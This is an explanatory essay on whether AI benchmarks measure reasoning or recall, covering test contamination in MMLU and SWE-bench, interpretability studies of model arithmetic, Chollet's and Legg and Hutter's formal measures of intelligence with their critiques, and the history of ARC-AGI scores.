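Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share c of a test's questions and gets a share p of the others right. Its score is then c + (1 − c)p. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found contamination in 13.8% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. If a model had memorised the answers to all of those questions and got 80% of the others right, it would score 0.138 + 0.862 × 0.8, or about 83%. That is only about 3 points more than the 80% it would score without contamination.

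Yet rewording the questions reduced accuracy by 7 points on average across six models, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. By the formula, 13.8% contamination could account for a 7-point drop only if the models would get about half of unfamiliar questions right. Either the models had memorised more than 13.8% of the questions, or the rewording made some questions harder. Both are plausible, since a looser measure found signs of memorisation in 72.5% of the questions, and a small change of wording can alter the meaning of a question about law.

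Contamination did more damage to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public Python projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the project's code, and hidden tests check the result. AI companies widely used the benchmark to measure progress in programming, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons. The problems and the human programmers' solutions are public, and models had evidently trained on some of them.

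OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorised solutions by having GPT-5 question them about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and could adapt its questions, a second model checked that it had not revealed too much.

A model that can recite a solution when asked may still have solved the problem without using it. One example from GPT-5.2 is stronger evidence of recall, because the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added a setting of that name in about version 4.1. OpenAI lists 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though they should have been almost impossible to solve from the description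 alone.

Many of the tests were also faulty. Engineers examined 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Some tests rejected correct solutions, for example because a function had a different name. A model without inside knowledge could therefore hardly score above 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, so further gains were likely to reflect memory more than skill. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

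OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least about a tenth of the benchmark. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass. Broken tests can also hide a real skill, so the scores are poor evidence for or against a model's ability.

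### Easy questions and consistency

A model that has a general rule should be able to apply it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The team wrote new starting questions, and 432 of the 544 questions remain private (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*), so stored answers are unlikely to explain high scores.

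The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They passed an average of 85.8% of the question families, where passing required answering all four variants correctly on four tries each.

Passing 86% of the families is better than it may seem, because a pass requires 16 correct answers. If a model was right 97% of the time and its mistakes were spread at random, it would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of the families. The higher actual figure means that the mistakes were concentrated in a few families. At the same 3% error rate, a model that fails 14% of families makes between three and four mistakes, on average, in each family it fails. It still gets most of the answers right in those families, so it seems to have the skill but use it unreliably.

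Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to errors of perception, such as miscounting objects, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text. A model may be able to count and still miss one of the mugs. The team also started only from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the set is not a fair sample of easy questions. The results still help in judging claims that a model has mastered counting, since a single correct answer is weak evidence of that.

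### How models do arithmetic

Researchers can also study the calculations inside a model rather than only its answers. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues did this for arithmetic in several small language models, including the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They ran a model on two problems and copied the internal values of one component from one run into the other. If this changed the answer, the component had contributed to it. They then looked at individual neurons, the units inside such components, to see which problems activated them and which answers they made more likely.

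Many neurons followed narrow rules of thumb, or heuristics. One might favour answers between 150 and 180 whenever the correct result falls in that range, and another might respond to numbers that leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Together, several weak heuristics can identify a single answer. For 226 − 68, one group of neurons might favour answers from 150 to 180, another answers ending in 8, and a third answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two groups leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 has the right remainder.

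When Nikankin's team switched off the neurons whose heuristics applied to a problem, accuracy fell much more than when they switched off the same number of other neurons. This is good evidence that the heuristics helped produce the answers. The team concluded that the models use neither a proper algorithm nor a memorised table. There are a million pairs of numbers below 1,000, and heuristics can cover pairs that never appeared in training. But unlike the school method of carrying digits, they do not guarantee a correct answer or extend naturally to longer numbers.

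Other studies describe more orderly methods. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three models of similar size represent numbers partly as angles and add them by a form of rotation, much like the small network that learned modular addition. Anthropic researchers reported the same year that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that works out that it must end in 5. Such a narrow rule can also be useful in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The part of the model that handles numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of a numbered journal volume, which required the same sum.

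Switching off a component can prove that it matters for the problems tested, but not that the model has no other method. These experiments also studied answers that a model gives in one step. A reasoning model can write out a long sum digit by digit or run a program, as Opus 5.5 did when it checked its exam answers. Its heuristics then only have to be good enough for each small step.

Some researchers have looked for a more general internal sign of recall. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and a weighted sum of them is called a direction. In 2025 Yihuai Hong and colleagues argued that a single direction controls the balance between reasoning and memory. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate questions that need reasoning from those that need facts, but asks whether it stays the same after further training. Even a stable direction would mainly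 distinguish kinds of question, so it would not show whether a model solved a particular mathematics problem by applying a general rule or by following a familiar pattern.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can make excellent predictions without learning the law that explains them. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict their future positions almost perfectly. They wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

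The network dealt only in positions, so the researchers could not ask it directly whether it used Newton's law. Instead they trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, using only a few examples. With so little new data, its predictions for other cases depended on the priors from its earlier training. If it had organised its knowledge of orbits around Newton's law, those predictions should have followed the law.

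The team used a program to search for formulas that fit the predicted forces. The formulas it found bore no resemblance to Newton's law and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. General-purpose language models that were given some of the forces as examples did no better, although their training data must have included Newton's law many times.

Vafa's method tests what a network can easily do next with what it has learned. It can show that a particular law does not guide the network's predictions in a new task, but it can't identify the method the network used for the original task, which may have been quite general. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler described how planets move along ellipses, decades before Newton explained why, and Kepler's rules work for any planet that orbits a star undisturbed. A network that had learned something like these rules would predict new orbits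 well without needing to represent force. But the rules would not extend to tides or falling apples, which Newton's law also covers.

### Problems that nobody had solved

An unsolved problem has no answer to memorise. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof produced with the company's model Claude. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), Alpöge guided the approach, but Claude was far ahead by the end. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Kelly and colleagues also mention formally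 verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow.

Claude could not have recalled a proof that did not yet exist. It could have recalled many of the techniques, as a human mathematician would, but someone or something still had to find a combination that worked. A new proof is therefore much stronger evidence against simple recall than a good score on an altered school test.

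A model's success in mathematics does not show that it could do as well in a subject with less to learn from. Mathematicians have published an enormous number of proofs, and a program such as Lean can reliably check whether a new proof is correct. Developers can train a model by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the attempts that pass. The model can also use the checker while working on a problem. If each attempt at a step has a 1% chance of being right, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Without a checker, the model would still make about five correct attempts among the 500, but it would have no sure way to identify them.

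Even with a checker, a model needs judgement about what to try. If a proof needs ten steps and each has 100 plausible options, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a serious proof needs far more than ten steps. The model must therefore recognise promising steps in a problem it has never seen, which is a form of generalisation. How far this ability extends beyond mathematics is a separate question. KataGo also finds excellent moves in positions that nobody has seen, but it had a weakness that amateurs could exploit.

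### Is reasoning tied to familiar subjects?

In its account of the field as of March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation claims that reasoning models can automate work in any domain where the underlying model has enough knowledge and there is exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. The foundation takes this as a strong sign that AI reasoning is tied to domain knowledge in a way that, it argues, human reasoning is not. In its view, models still depend on training for particular tasks, but they now learn particular chains of reasoning instead of particular answers.

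This argument is incomplete because even if models succeed wherever both conditions hold, they may also succeed where one does not. Showing that reasoning depends on these conditions would require evidence that models fail without them. The difference between models and people is also smaller than the argument implies. Players could barely finish Dubey and colleagues' video game once the graphics kept them from using what they knew about objects, and an expert in one field can reason badly in another.

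Mathematics meets both conditions better than almost any other subject, so the new mathematics fits the claim, but it can't rule out the view that models have acquired a more general ability to reason. The altered tests partially support the claim. In *MemoReason*, models were less accurate when the same reasoning used invented facts, but the loss was at most 15.7%, which suggests that familiarity helps models reason but isn't essential. The agents in *TwinLab-Bench* usually followed new evidence in scientific problems, where feedback is seldom as exact as in mathematics.

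The studies of models' inner workings help less with this question. Nikankin's study of addition heuristics and Vafa's study of planetary orbits show that models can do well with methods narrower than the textbook rule, which makes the foundation's account believable. But both subjects have plentiful data and exact answers, so these studies don't compare familiar domains with unfamiliar ones.

A better test needs a subject with clear rules and checkable answers but few worked examples. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) uses retrograde chess, in which the solver works out from a position what must have happened earlier in the game. Puzzle archives often give the final sequence of moves without the reasoning behind it. GPT-6 Astra failed to give the required answer in 22 of 24 attempts without tools, and in 18 of 24 when it could run code. Its errors included rejecting game histories that were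 possible and treating a temporary obstacle as permanent.

This is some of the best evidence for the claim, because the model knows the rules of chess and has helped with mathematical research. However, it comes from only 12 puzzles, with two attempts at each under each condition, and people find such puzzles hard too. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the claim, unless its training included many similar games.

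How we interpret the two results also depends on what counts as a domain. Chess is extremely well documented, but retrograde chess is not. If supporters of the claim can define the domain after seeing the result, they can attribute any failure to missing knowledge and any success to sufficient knowledge. To avoid this, researchers could train a model on thousands of retrograde chess puzzles with full solutions, and state beforehand which other kinds of backward reasoning should improve. If the model became good at the chess puzzles but no better at, say, working out how a scrambled file reached its present state, the foundation's claim would be much more convincing.

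## Can a measure of intelligence correct for priors and experience?

Whether a system reasons or merely knows its subject is hard to settle, partly because there is no agreed way to separate what the system achieved from what it was given. Chollet proposed a method in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. His formula gives a system more credit for a skill if it started with little relevant information, received little during training, and still had to go well beyond what the training required. He measures all three by the length of computer programs so that they share one scale.

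### Tasks, systems and skill programs

In Chollet's scheme, a *task* produces situations and scores the responses to them. The *intelligent system* does not respond to the situations itself but writes a *skill program* that does. For a game-playing network, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program. Training repeats four steps:

1. The task produces a situation.
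2. The system writes a skill program, which responds to the situation.
3. The task returns a score and other feedback.
4. The system updates itself, using the situation, the response and the feedback.

The *curriculum* is the full sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training. After training, the system writes a final skill program that it can no longer revise, although the program may keep a memory of its own. The evaluator then tests the program's skill on further situations, but intelligence is a property of the system that wrote the program.

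### Measuring information by program length

The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols s, written H(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints s. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which a very short program can print with a loop. A long random string has no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the string.

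H(s₁ | s₂) is the length of the shortest program that prints s₁ given s₂ as input. It is close to zero if s₂ already contains s₁, and about equal to H(s₁) if the two strings are unrelated.

A skill program is also a string of symbols, so we can measure its complexity in the same way. The formula uses two such programs. *Sol* is the shortest program that reaches a chosen skill level, θ, in the final test. *TrainSol* is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. In Chollet's example of points on a line, the rule "x is above 0" can serve as TrainSol. That rule gets the new point wrong, so Sol must be a different program.

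### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

Let IS₀ be the system before training and ISₜ the system at training step t. Suppose that Sol is 1,000 bits long. The formula for priors is:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol)

P is the share of the solution that the untrained system already contains. If writing Sol takes 1,000 bits from scratch and 800 bits given the untrained system, P is 200/1,000, or 0.2.

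Experience adds up the relevant information in the data from each training step:

E = Σₜ [H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol)

If the system is 700 bits short of the solution at some step, and the new data would reduce that to 690, the step adds 0.01 to E. A repeated lesson counts again only if the system failed to absorb it before, so E can exceed 1 for a poor learner.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when both the untrained system and TrainSol are available:

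GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

If it takes 500 more bits to write Sol, GD is 0.5. Chollet also gives a simpler version without IS₀. Including IS₀ makes the measure developer-aware, because anything the developers built in no longer counts as difficulty the system overcame.

Chollet describes GD as the part of the solution that the training solution "explains", but this formula gives the part left unexplained. He must have meant the formula, because he goes on to say that difficulty is high when good behaviour in the test has to differ a lot from the simplest behaviour that works in training.

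### The whole measure

For one task and one curriculum, a system's contribution is θ × GD / (P + E). The full measure averages this over possible curricula and over a set of tasks, called the scope:

I = average over tasks T in the scope of [ω_T × θ_T × Σ_C Pr(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here ω_T is the value the evaluator places on a task, and Pr(C) is the probability of a curriculum C that leads to the required skill. A second version uses the highest skill the system can reach instead of a fixed θ.

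The following invented example compares three systems that reach the same skill on one task. Skill and value are both 1, and each system has only one possible curriculum.

| System | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hard-coded | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Trained on nearly everything | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Generalises | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The three systems would tie on an ordinary benchmark. By Chollet's measure, the generalising system scores about 19 times as high as the hard-coded one and 49 times as high as the heavily trained one. Most of that difference comes from GD, which differs by factors of 10 and 25, while P + E differs by a factor of about two. GD can vary this much on a single task because it depends on what each system started with and what its training covered. A system trained on nearly every situation has almost nothing left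 to generalise to.

### Can anyone calculate it?

No program can compute H for every string. Any program that outputs the string gives an upper limit on H, because the shortest such program cannot be longer, but no general method can rule out a shorter one. P is a difference between two such quantities, so upper limits on both do not give an upper limit on P. Gurevich (2024) adds in *On a measure of intelligence* that no computable function can estimate H to within a fixed error.

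H also depends on the programming language, but changing the language alters H by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. Theorists often ignore this constant, but Gurevich shows that it can greatly change GD, because GD is a ratio. If the numerator is 1 bit and the denominator is 100 bits, GD is 0.01. In a language where both take a million more bits, GD becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1.

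Nobody would choose such a language, but a much smaller constant can distort the results. Suppose that Sol is 1,000 bits long in the example above and that a second language adds 1,000 bits to every program. The constant cancels in the numerators of P and E, but not in GD. The generalising system's contribution rises from 1.0 to 3.0, while the hard-coded system's rises from 0.05 to 1.1. A lead of 19 to 1 shrinks to less than 3 to 1, although neither system has changed.

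Gurevich accepts in principle that an evaluator could use one fixed language with as little built-in information as possible. He notes that Chollet proves no theorems with the formula and concludes that it works better as inspiration than as a literal measure.

Legg and Hutter defend uncomputable definitions in general. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, although nobody can check for every pattern. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. The same argument applies to intelligence, since developers can fit a system to any fixed benchmark. This argument justifies an ideal that no test fully captures, but a good ideal must still rank systems consistently, and the choice of language affects that too.

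Another approach is to use tasks whose difficulty is easy to count. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) builds small artificial worlds from combinations of rules and sets the difficulty by how many rules, and which ones, are kept out of training. The paper describes its first three levels as testing only local generalisation, and the fourth as a small step towards broad generalisation. Chollet wanted to be able to compare any task with any other. This method doesn't allow that, but researchers can actually carry it out.

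### Very small priors and experience

The formula has no upper limit, because P + E can be arbitrarily small. If P and E are both 0.001 and GD is 0.9, the contribution is 450. One such task in a scope of a hundred adds 4.5 to the average, while the other 99 together add only 0.99 if they contribute 1.0 each. A tiny error in estimating P for that one task could therefore greatly change the average.

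In many cases P + E cannot be that small. A program that makes no random choices can use only what its developers built in and what training supplied. If it ends up writing Sol itself, these two sources must together contain all of Sol, so P + E must be about 1 or more. The generalising system in the table has a P + E of only 0.5, so it must have found another program that does equally well, or been lucky. If its experience were 0.8 instead of 0.3, its contribution would be 0.5, still more than nine times the hard-coded system's.

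But systems do not have to find the shortest solution, which creates a loophole. Suppose a lock opens to either of two unrelated random codes, one with 1,000 binary digits and the other with 1,001, and training reveals neither. Sol is then the program that prints the shorter code. If a programmer builds a system that contains only the longer code, the system has no information about Sol. P and E are almost zero and GD is almost 1, so the score is enormous even though the programmer supplied the answer. To close the loophole, the formula would have to measure the system's information about every adequate solution and use the highest value.

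### Credit for finding the simplest rule

Intelligence tests often ask for the next number in a series such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but Legg and Hutter give a longer formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. They consider it an important part of intelligence to prefer the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor.

Chollet's measure gives no credit for it. The shortest rule for the first four numbers also produces the fifth, so TrainSol and Sol are the same program and generalisation difficulty is about zero. Chollet intended this, because he wanted to distinguish intelligence from fitting a simple curve to known data. But it creates a problem for ARC, his own test. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) points out that solving an ARC puzzle means finding the simplest rule that fits its examples.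 If each puzzle counts as a task, its generalisation difficulty should be close to zero, however hard people find it.

The measure makes more sense if the whole collection of puzzles counts as one task. The training puzzles are then the curriculum, and the skill program has to solve new puzzles with different rules. Such a program may need to be very different from the shortest one that solves only the training puzzles, so generalization difficulty (GD) can be high. The result depends on what the evaluator counts as one task.

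### Knowledge of how to learn

Some priors are about how to look for an answer rather than the answer itself. Chollet writes that these priors about learning, such as assumptions about cause and effect, are part of intelligence, so a test should not try to control for them. Yet IS₀ in his formula is the entire untrained system, including its method of learning. If Sol uses anything from that method, such as the assumption that neighbouring points share a label, P, the measure of priors, goes up.

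The effect is smaller than it may seem. P includes only information that helps to write the solution, so a talent for designing useful experiments doesn't add to P if the finished program doesn't need it. Good learning priors can also reduce E. Suppose a slow learner has P = 0.1 and E = 1.9 because it had to repeat many of its lessons, while a better learner has P = 0.2 and E = 0.8. If GD is 0.5 for both, the slow learner scores 0.25 and the better one scores 0.5, despite its larger priors.

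Even so, part of what Chollet calls intelligence lowers a system's score. Taking it out of P would require a clear line between knowing about a task and knowing how to learn, and the assumption about neighbouring points is both. Pfister and Jud describe the underlying trade-off. The more a designer assumes about the world, the more efficiently a system can learn, but the fewer problems it suits and the greater the risk that an assumption is false. Under their own definition, a system is more intelligent if it achieves more diverse goals in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge. This definition avoids the faults of Chollet's formula largely because it doesn't specify how to measure or weigh these factors.

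### The choice of tasks

The evaluator decides which tasks are in scope and how much each one counts, and those decisions can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system scores 0.8 on every board game and 0.1 on every household task, while another scores 0.2 and 0.6. With 80 board games and 20 household tasks, the first system leads 0.66 to 0.28 on average. With 20 board games and 80 household tasks, the second leads 0.52 to 0.24.

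Chollet accepts this and recommends a scope based on human abilities. ARC Prize, which uses his definition in words, describes artificial general intelligence as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) calls Chollet's definition inconsistent because he aims at general intelligence while conceding that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. The paper argues that people are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player in history, plays poorly compared with an ordinary chess program.

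Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

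They object mainly to Chollet's use of the word "general". He states the scope of his measure openly, and nothing in his formula requires that scope to be human. Their own proposal, to measure how quickly a system adapts to new and important tasks, also needs someone to decide which tasks are important.

### Is efficient learning the same as intelligence?

Chen (2026) objects in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that a definition based on learning efficiency implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up, since children learn better than adults in many studies. Chollet's formula could make this worse, because it counts an adult's extra knowledge as priors (P). A defender of the definition can accept that children are better at acquiring some skills while adults have more of them, but people don't ordinarily use the word "intelligence" that way.

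Chen also argues that which of two learners is more efficient can depend on the level of skill required. Suppose one student scores 90% on a test after 10 lessons and 99% after 60, while another needs 20 lessons to reach 90% but only 40 to reach 99%. The first learns more efficiently if the required score is 90%, but the second does if it is 99%. Chollet's threshold θ makes the comparison exact by setting the required skill level, but someone still has to choose θ.

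Chen also objects, less convincingly, that AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of data points quickly, so the definition would rank them far above people. But Chollet's formula measures information, not time, and all the relevant information in those data points adds to E. Chen does credit the definition with being testable and with directing attention to how systems learn instead of how much data large companies can afford.

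The formula also leaves out computing power. A system that checks a trillion possible programs can score as high as one that finds the answer almost at once. Chollet recognises that evaluators may also care about computation, time, energy and risk, but his formula measures only how efficiently a system uses information.

Gurevich reports a more basic challenge from Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who has proposed his own model of "educability". Valiant asks what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model describes. One answer is that it describes how some learners gain more skill than others from the same information. That difference is worth measuring even if intelligence involves more than this, or doesn't depend on how a system acquired its skill.

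### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's measure, published twelve years before Chollet's, does not subtract priors or experience. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent replies with actions. Their formula for an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

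V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K is algorithmic complexity, which Chollet calls H. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a simple agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation. Deep Blue's V is very high for chess, but chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others, so its total is very low. The simple agent can't play good chess, but it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments.

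The measure therefore penalises narrowness, but it treats priors very differently from Chollet's. On the single task in the worked example, the hard-coded system would probably score highest, because it earns rewards from the start while the others are still learning. The generalising system would overtake it only by doing better in other environments. Learning quickly also raises the score, because an agent loses less reward while it learns, but having the answer built in raises it more. Legg and Hutter write that dealing with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, yet their formula gives full credit to an agent that does so.

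They don't mind how an agent works inside, and they reject including resource limits in the definition. If a rat had human-level abilities, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. But brain size is different from the amount of help a learner has had. We might well be more impressed by someone who learned mathematics from one book than by someone equally good who had twenty years of lessons.

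Broad tests don't completely rule out prepared answers either. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine almost the whole score. Enough prepared responses to these simpler environments could in principle earn most of the score. There would be far too many responses to prepare, so this loophole matters less in practice than the ones in Chollet's formula.

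Legg and Hutter's measure also depends on the language. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score when it uses the same language as the measure. It begins by giving each environment the same weight as the measure does, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI can score close to the minimum if the measure uses a different language. They also prove that any computable agent can score close to the maximum with a suitable language.

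Part of their proof uses a "dogmatic prior". They choose a language that gives a very high weight to an environment where departing from some fixed behaviour, such as doing nothing, means zero reward forever. An AIXI that starts with this prior keeps to the fixed behaviour unless it expects almost no reward from it, so it never finds out whether departing would really end its reward. Because the measure also gives this environment a high weight, an agent has to keep to the fixed behaviour there to score well. The measure doesn't penalize an agent for its priors, but it contains a prior of its own and gives higher scores to agents whose assumptions agree with it.

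Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of language could change the ranking. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines if evaluators kept to simple languages. Leike and Hutter's examples use contrived languages, so they don't refute that expectation, but nobody has found a uniquely natural language that would settle the matter. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to turn the definition into a practical test. An evaluator can generate environments at random, run an agent in each and weight the results, but still has to choose the language used to generate the environments.

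Some critics reject program length altogether. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) calls both measures highly subjective, because a program's complexity depends on what interprets it. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) argues that complexity describes a rule's form, not what the rule does. It treats intelligence as the ability to generalise from few examples, which is close to Chollet's idea but doesn't use his units. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses Legg and Hutter's link between intelligence and good decisions, but rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify the weights.

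### Chollet's rules for a fair test

Since nobody can calculate the formula, Chollet also derives practical rules from it. He recommends comparing systems only if they have a common scope and similar priors. A good test of intelligence should:

- state what it measures, and show that success on it predicts success on other tasks within that scope;
- give the same result when other researchers repeat it;
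- measure more than skill, using only tasks that are new to both the system and its developers;
- state how much generalisation it requires, at least as local, broad or extreme;
- limit experience, and avoid tasks for which developers can generate as much training data as they like;
- list every prior that it assumes;
- treat people and machines fairly, by assuming only priors that people have and requiring only a human-sized amount of practice.

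Most of these rules are meant to hold priors and experience constant, so the evaluator doesn't have to calculate them. If two systems begin with the same relevant knowledge and get the same few examples, a difference in skill probably reflects how well they use that information. ARC-AGI is Chollet's attempt to build a test that meets these conditions.

Listing every prior is difficult even for simple puzzles. Pfister and Jud note that ARC puzzles use the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which Chollet's list of priors leaves out. The list includes addition, and some puzzles use multiplication, which can be derived from addition. If derived operations are allowed, division and prime numbers might be too, so it is unclear where the list ends.

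A complete list would still describe only the priors the test requires, not the priors a system already has. A language model's earlier training counts as part of its priors for a new puzzle, and that training may have included thousands of similar puzzles. Two systems can therefore take the same test under the same rules with very different values of P. The evaluator would need access to their training data to detect the difference.

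The requirement that a test should predict success elsewhere is also hard to meet. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, rates Chollet's approach highly for being measurable and for testing unfamiliar tasks, but bases those ratings on ARC-AGI, not the formula. He says the sharpest criticism of ARC-AGI is that it may measure only an aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. Defenders answer that the puzzles are diverse and easy for people, so a failure reveals a real gap. This is a reasonable defence of the conclusions drawn about systems that fail. If a system passes, someone still has to check whether it also learns efficiently on tasks that look nothing like the puzzles.

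## What happened to the tests designed to block both routes?

By December 2026 AI systems had passed all three versions of ARC-AGI, the tests that Chollet designed so that neither built-in knowledge nor heavy practice would be enough to pass. Each new version blocked methods that had worked on an earlier one. Developers responded partly with systems that adapt better to unfamiliar problems and partly with new ways of practising, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

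### ARC-AGI-1: a new rule every time

The 2019 version of ARC has 1,000 puzzles, 200 of which the organisers kept private. The puzzles rely only on Core Knowledge, to limit the advantage from priors, and each has its own rule, so that practising on other puzzles helps less. People find most of the puzzles easy. Chollet and colleagues report that the two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

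Language models did very poorly on these tests. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet gave scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Four years of larger models and more training text had barely raised the scores, while a search through hand-written operations had reached about 20% in 2020.

Progress had stalled until systems began using test-time training. A neural network's weights normally stay fixed after training, but with this method the system keeps adjusting them for each new puzzle, using that puzzle's examples. If a puzzle has three example pairs, the system can hide each pair's answer in turn and train the network to predict it from the other two pairs, which gives three exercises. Rotating and mirroring the grids gives eight versions of each, or 24 exercises, and swapping colours gives thousands more. The network then predicts the real answer.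 *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this method reached 53.5% on the private puzzles in 2024.

The method is much closer to what Chollet had in mind than a search through fixed operations is, because the network itself changes in response to a rule it has never seen. It still depends on priors. Whoever chose to rotate the puzzles and swap their colours assumed that the results would still be sensible puzzles, much as Liao and Gu did when they designed CompressARC.

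In December 2024 OpenAI's o3-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7% on private puzzles within ARC Prize's $10,000 spending limit. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%. Chollet also disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model on the public training puzzles. This broke no rule, since the organisers published those puzzles to teach the format and the Core Knowledge that the test assumes. But he gave no score for the same model without that training, so his statement doesn't show how much it helped.

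Practice on a few hundred public puzzles is unlikely to explain the whole jump. The puzzles had been on the internet since 2019, so earlier models could have learned from them too. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, even the latest models did poorly on this version in March 2026 without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning at length before answering therefore seems to have mattered more than having seen the puzzles.

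*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of o3 at about $4,500 per puzzle. A year after o3, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for less than $12 per puzzle.

### ARC-AGI-2: longer rules

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new test kept the coloured grids and the restriction to Core Knowledge but made the rules longer. In many puzzles, each step depends on the result of the previous one, or a shape serves as a symbol whose meaning the solver has to work out from the examples. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on the earlier version.

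Longer rules make brute-force search much harder, since a library of 100 operations gives 100 million four-step programs. They also make the puzzles harder for people. The organisers describe ARC-AGI-2 as fully solvable by humans because each puzzle was solved by at least two testers, but Vahdati and colleagues note that the average tester solved 60%.

NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won the 2025 competition with 24.03% on the private puzzles. Competition entries have to run on limited hardware, and this one used a small language model with 4 billion parameters. The team trained it on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles, then used test-time training on the real ones.

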